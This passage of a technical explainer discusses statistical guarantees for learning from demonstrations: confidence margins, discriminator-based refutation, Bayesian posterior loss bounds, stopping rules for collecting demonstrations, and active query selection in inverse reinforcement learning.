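s·√(2L/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1)), where L = ln(4N/δ).

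With 500 demonstrations and 1,000 tests, this margin is 0.074 for s = 0.1 and 0.159 for s = 0.5, compared with 0.103 from Hoeffding's inequality. The second term shrinks as 1/n, so low variance helps more in larger samples. With 2,120 demonstrations and s = 0.1, the margin is 0.023, compared with 0.050 from Hoeffding's inequality. The certificate is then the largest value, across all tests, of the measured gap plus that test's margins. A developer who wants to use whichever bound turns out smaller has to divide δ between the two.

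In all these margins, n is the number of independent demonstrations. Suppose the 500 recordings come from 25 drivers with 20 trips each. If the expert is the average of these particular drivers, the trips can count as 500 independent recordings, and the margin remains 0.103. If the 25 drivers are a sample from a larger population that the learner should match, the developer should average each driver's trips first and use n = 25. The margin is then 0.46, and recording more trips by the same drivers would not reduce it.

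A single long recording cut into 500 pieces raises a similar problem, because neighbouring pieces share traffic and weather. The developer needs either separate recordings or a mixing assumption like that of Chen and colleagues.

### Refuting with a trained discriminator

A trained discriminator can prove that a policy falls short. The developer trains it on some of the demonstrations, freezes it, and evaluates it on the remaining demonstrations and on new rollouts. The frozen discriminator is a single test, so the calculation needs no union bound.

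Suppose the discriminator correctly classifies 65% of the steps in an equal mix of expert and learner behaviour. Under a reward of 1 for every step it classifies as the expert's, the measured gap is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30. With 100 held-out demonstrations and 50,000 rollouts, the margins are 0.136 and 0.006, so the true gap under this reward is at least 0.30 − 0.136 − 0.006 = 0.158, with 95% confidence. If the reward belongs to the family, a correct certificate for the whole family must also be at least 0.158.

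An accuracy of 51% would limit the gap on this one function to 0.162 but would not limit it for any other function in the class. The discriminator may also have trained badly, as may have happened in the *KlaskTron-IL* experiment.

To certify a whole class, the developer needs the largest measured gap over the class, or an upper limit on it. Training a discriminator gives only a lower limit. For linear and kernel rewards, a formula gives the largest gap. For neural networks, the empirical Rademacher complexity can supply a margin, but finding the worst network is generally intractable. The developer can add frozen networks to the list of tests, but the certificate then covers no other networks.

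Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee for a family that is too large to list. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies the probability that a policy reaches a chosen performance level on a new task. It samples tasks at random, computes a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance in each, and counts how many bounds fall below that level. Part of the permitted failure probability covers error from estimating performance with rollouts in each task, and the rest covers error from sampling a limited number of tasks.

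The same idea works for rewards. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 rewards at random, independently of the demonstrations and the policy, and certifies a gap of at most 0.15 on all of them. If more than 0.3% of the distribution had larger gaps, the chance of drawing none of those rewards would be below 5%. Allowing another 5% for the chance that the error margins fail, the developer has 90% confidence that at most 0.3% of rewards have a gap above 0.15. The result doesn't limit the size of the gap on that 0.3%, and the percentage depends on the distribution the developer chose.

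### Performance bounds from a posterior over rewards

Bayesian methods also start from a prior distribution over rewards, but they update it with the demonstrations. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses linear rewards whose weights have absolute values that sum to 1. Its prior treats all such weights as equally likely.

The update needs a model of how the expert chooses actions. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return, under a given reward function, after taking action a in state s. In this model, the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(c·Q(s, a)). At c = 0 the expert acts at random, and as c grows the expert's choices become nearly optimal. The update raises the probability of reward functions that make the recorded actions more likely, and the resulting distribution is the posterior.

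Brown and Niekum draw rewards from the posterior. For each one, they compute the evaluated policy's loss, which is the best possible return under that reward minus the policy's return. They then sort the losses to estimate the 95th percentile, known in finance as the 0.95 value-at-risk. Because the number of draws is limited, they use a slightly higher value. With their settings, which give about 495 draws, this is the 478th smallest loss instead of the 471st.

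They compared this bound with the one obtained by solving Syed and Schapire's 2007 formula for ε. The test used 200 random 81-cell grids with eight features, γ = 0.9 and an optimal expert. Returns are on the original discounted scale.

| Demonstrations | Posterior bound (0.95) | Bound from the 2007 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The posterior bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. Brown and Niekum calculate that the 2007 formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, but the formula as printed in their appendix gives about 11,800. No policy on these grids can lose more than 10, so all three values in the last column are vacuous.

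The comparison overstates how many demonstrations a worst-case certificate needs, because the 2007 formula includes allowances for training that a certificate for a finished policy does not need. Here the family has 16 extreme rewards, one for each combination of feature and sign, and the developer knows the dynamics. About 330 demonstrations are then enough for a margin of 0.94, which the developer adds to the largest measured difference. The posterior bound still needs only one demonstration to reach this level.

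Brown and Niekum also compared their bound with the largest measured feature difference, without any margin. The expert in this test was one driver, recorded for 100 steps, who changed lanes at random and never hit a car.

| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature difference | Posterior bound (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
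| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature difference ranks the safe policy last because its choice of lanes differs most from the recording. Brown and Niekum count this as an error. Under a uniform guarantee the ranking is correct, because the family includes a reward for using the left lane, on which the safe policy would do badly. The posterior gives such a reward low probability, since a driver who cared about the left lane would have stayed there.

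### Deciding when to stop recording

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) turns the posterior bound into a stopping rule. It rescales the loss so that an optimal policy scores 0 and a uniformly random one scores 1. The robot asks for more demonstrations until its bound on the 95th percentile of this loss falls below a threshold the user sets.

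In two simulated tasks with finitely many states, the rule almost always stopped correctly. It used at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that stops only when the policy predicts every held-out action. Stopping once the policy no longer changed was much less accurate, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged.

Trinh and colleagues also report how many demonstrations the older theorems require in grids with four features. For a threshold of 0.1, the 2004 formula gives 1.6 million and the 2007 formula gives 3.7 million. But the theorems count whole trajectories, while a demonstration in these grids is the best action in a single state. Both figures include the same allowances for training as Brown and Niekum's comparison.

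Eleven people then gave demonstrations. The rule stopped after they had covered 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in a driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the other two rules. Participants rated the rule's policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 14% of the participants' actions in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal.

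With the posterior rule, a developer can check the bound after every demonstration without correcting for repeated checks. If the prior and the model of the expert are right, the bound holds with its stated probability at each check, regardless of earlier results. A Hoeffding margin does need a correction, because a developer who checks often enough will eventually stop when the results look good by chance. Allowing for a stop at any number of demonstrations up to 1,000 raises the margin at 500 demonstrations from 0.103 to 0.132.

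### Choosing which demonstration to ask for

A learner with a posterior can also choose where the next demonstration starts. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) aim for a probably approximately correct (PAC) policy, which they define as one whose loss is at least ε with posterior probability no more than δ.

PAC-EIG compares the learner's action in each state with every alternative. The learner's action may be at least as good, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much. The method requests the demonstration with the highest expected information gain (EIG) about these comparisons.

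The guarantee follows from a limit on how long uncertainty can last. If no policy yet meets the criterion, the learner's action in some state is worse by at least ε(1 − γ) with probability at least δ/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. The expert would act differently there depending on whether the learner's action is good or bad, so watching the expert yields at least a certain expected amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite. Dividing it by this minimum gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries, for |A| actions and an expert whose c equals β:

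4 ln 3 · |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

One of their experiments used a grid of 100 cells with five actions, β = 4 and γ = 0.9. For ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives a bound of about 9 trillion queries. A version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the criterion after about 50 queries. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, but it does show that the method keeps learning until it meets the criterion. An earlier method in their experiments instead repeatedly queried a "jail" cell where every action has the same effect.

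Querying the state where the possible loss is largest can also waste queries. Suppose a first choice gains or loses 2 and leads to a second choice that gains or loses 10, and the learner does not know which actions gain and which lose. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss is largest from the first state, at 11, so Brown and Niekum's later query rule selects that state. If episodes start equally often in either state, this query lowers the expected loss only from 10.5 to 9.5, while a query at the second state would lower it to 1.

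The averages in a worst-case certificate cannot include demonstrations from chosen starting states, because those demonstrations don't measure how the expert performs from the usual ones.

### What the prior buys and what it risks

The Bayesian methods need fewer demonstrations because they infer more from each action. In a worst-case certificate, an expert's detour around a patch of red cells changes a few averages slightly. Under the Bayesian model, the same detour is evidence that red cells reduce the reward everywhere, because the expert is trying to maximise the reward and the learner knows which other routes were available.

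This inference depends on c, the expert's assumed reliability. Suppose two rewards start out equally likely, and each favours a different one of two actions by 0.1. If the expert takes the wrong action once, the true reward's posterior probability falls to 38% at c = 5 and to 0.7% at c = 50, where the 95th percentile may no longer reflect it. In Brown and Niekum's grids, when the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, bounds with c = 50 often fell below the true loss, while values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the learner knows c.

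Even with the right model, the probability that the bound holds is an average over the prior. If 1,000 rewards are equally likely, a bound that is correct 95% of the time could fail for the same 50 rewards on every set of demonstrations. The guarantee does not cover each reward individually, so it is weaker than those of both standard and robust evaluation. The 95th percentile also does not measure how badly the policy performs under the remaining 5% of rewards, so a policy can pass even if it would be disastrous under a reward with a posterior probability of 3%.

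A developer can use both methods on the same recordings if the demonstrations start from the usual distribution of states. The developer can use the posterior to decide when to stop recording, then compute a worst-case certificate for a fixed list of tests, such as collisions, where an unlikely reward would matter most. Because the stopping point depends on the recordings, the certificate needs the larger margin that allows for repeated checks.
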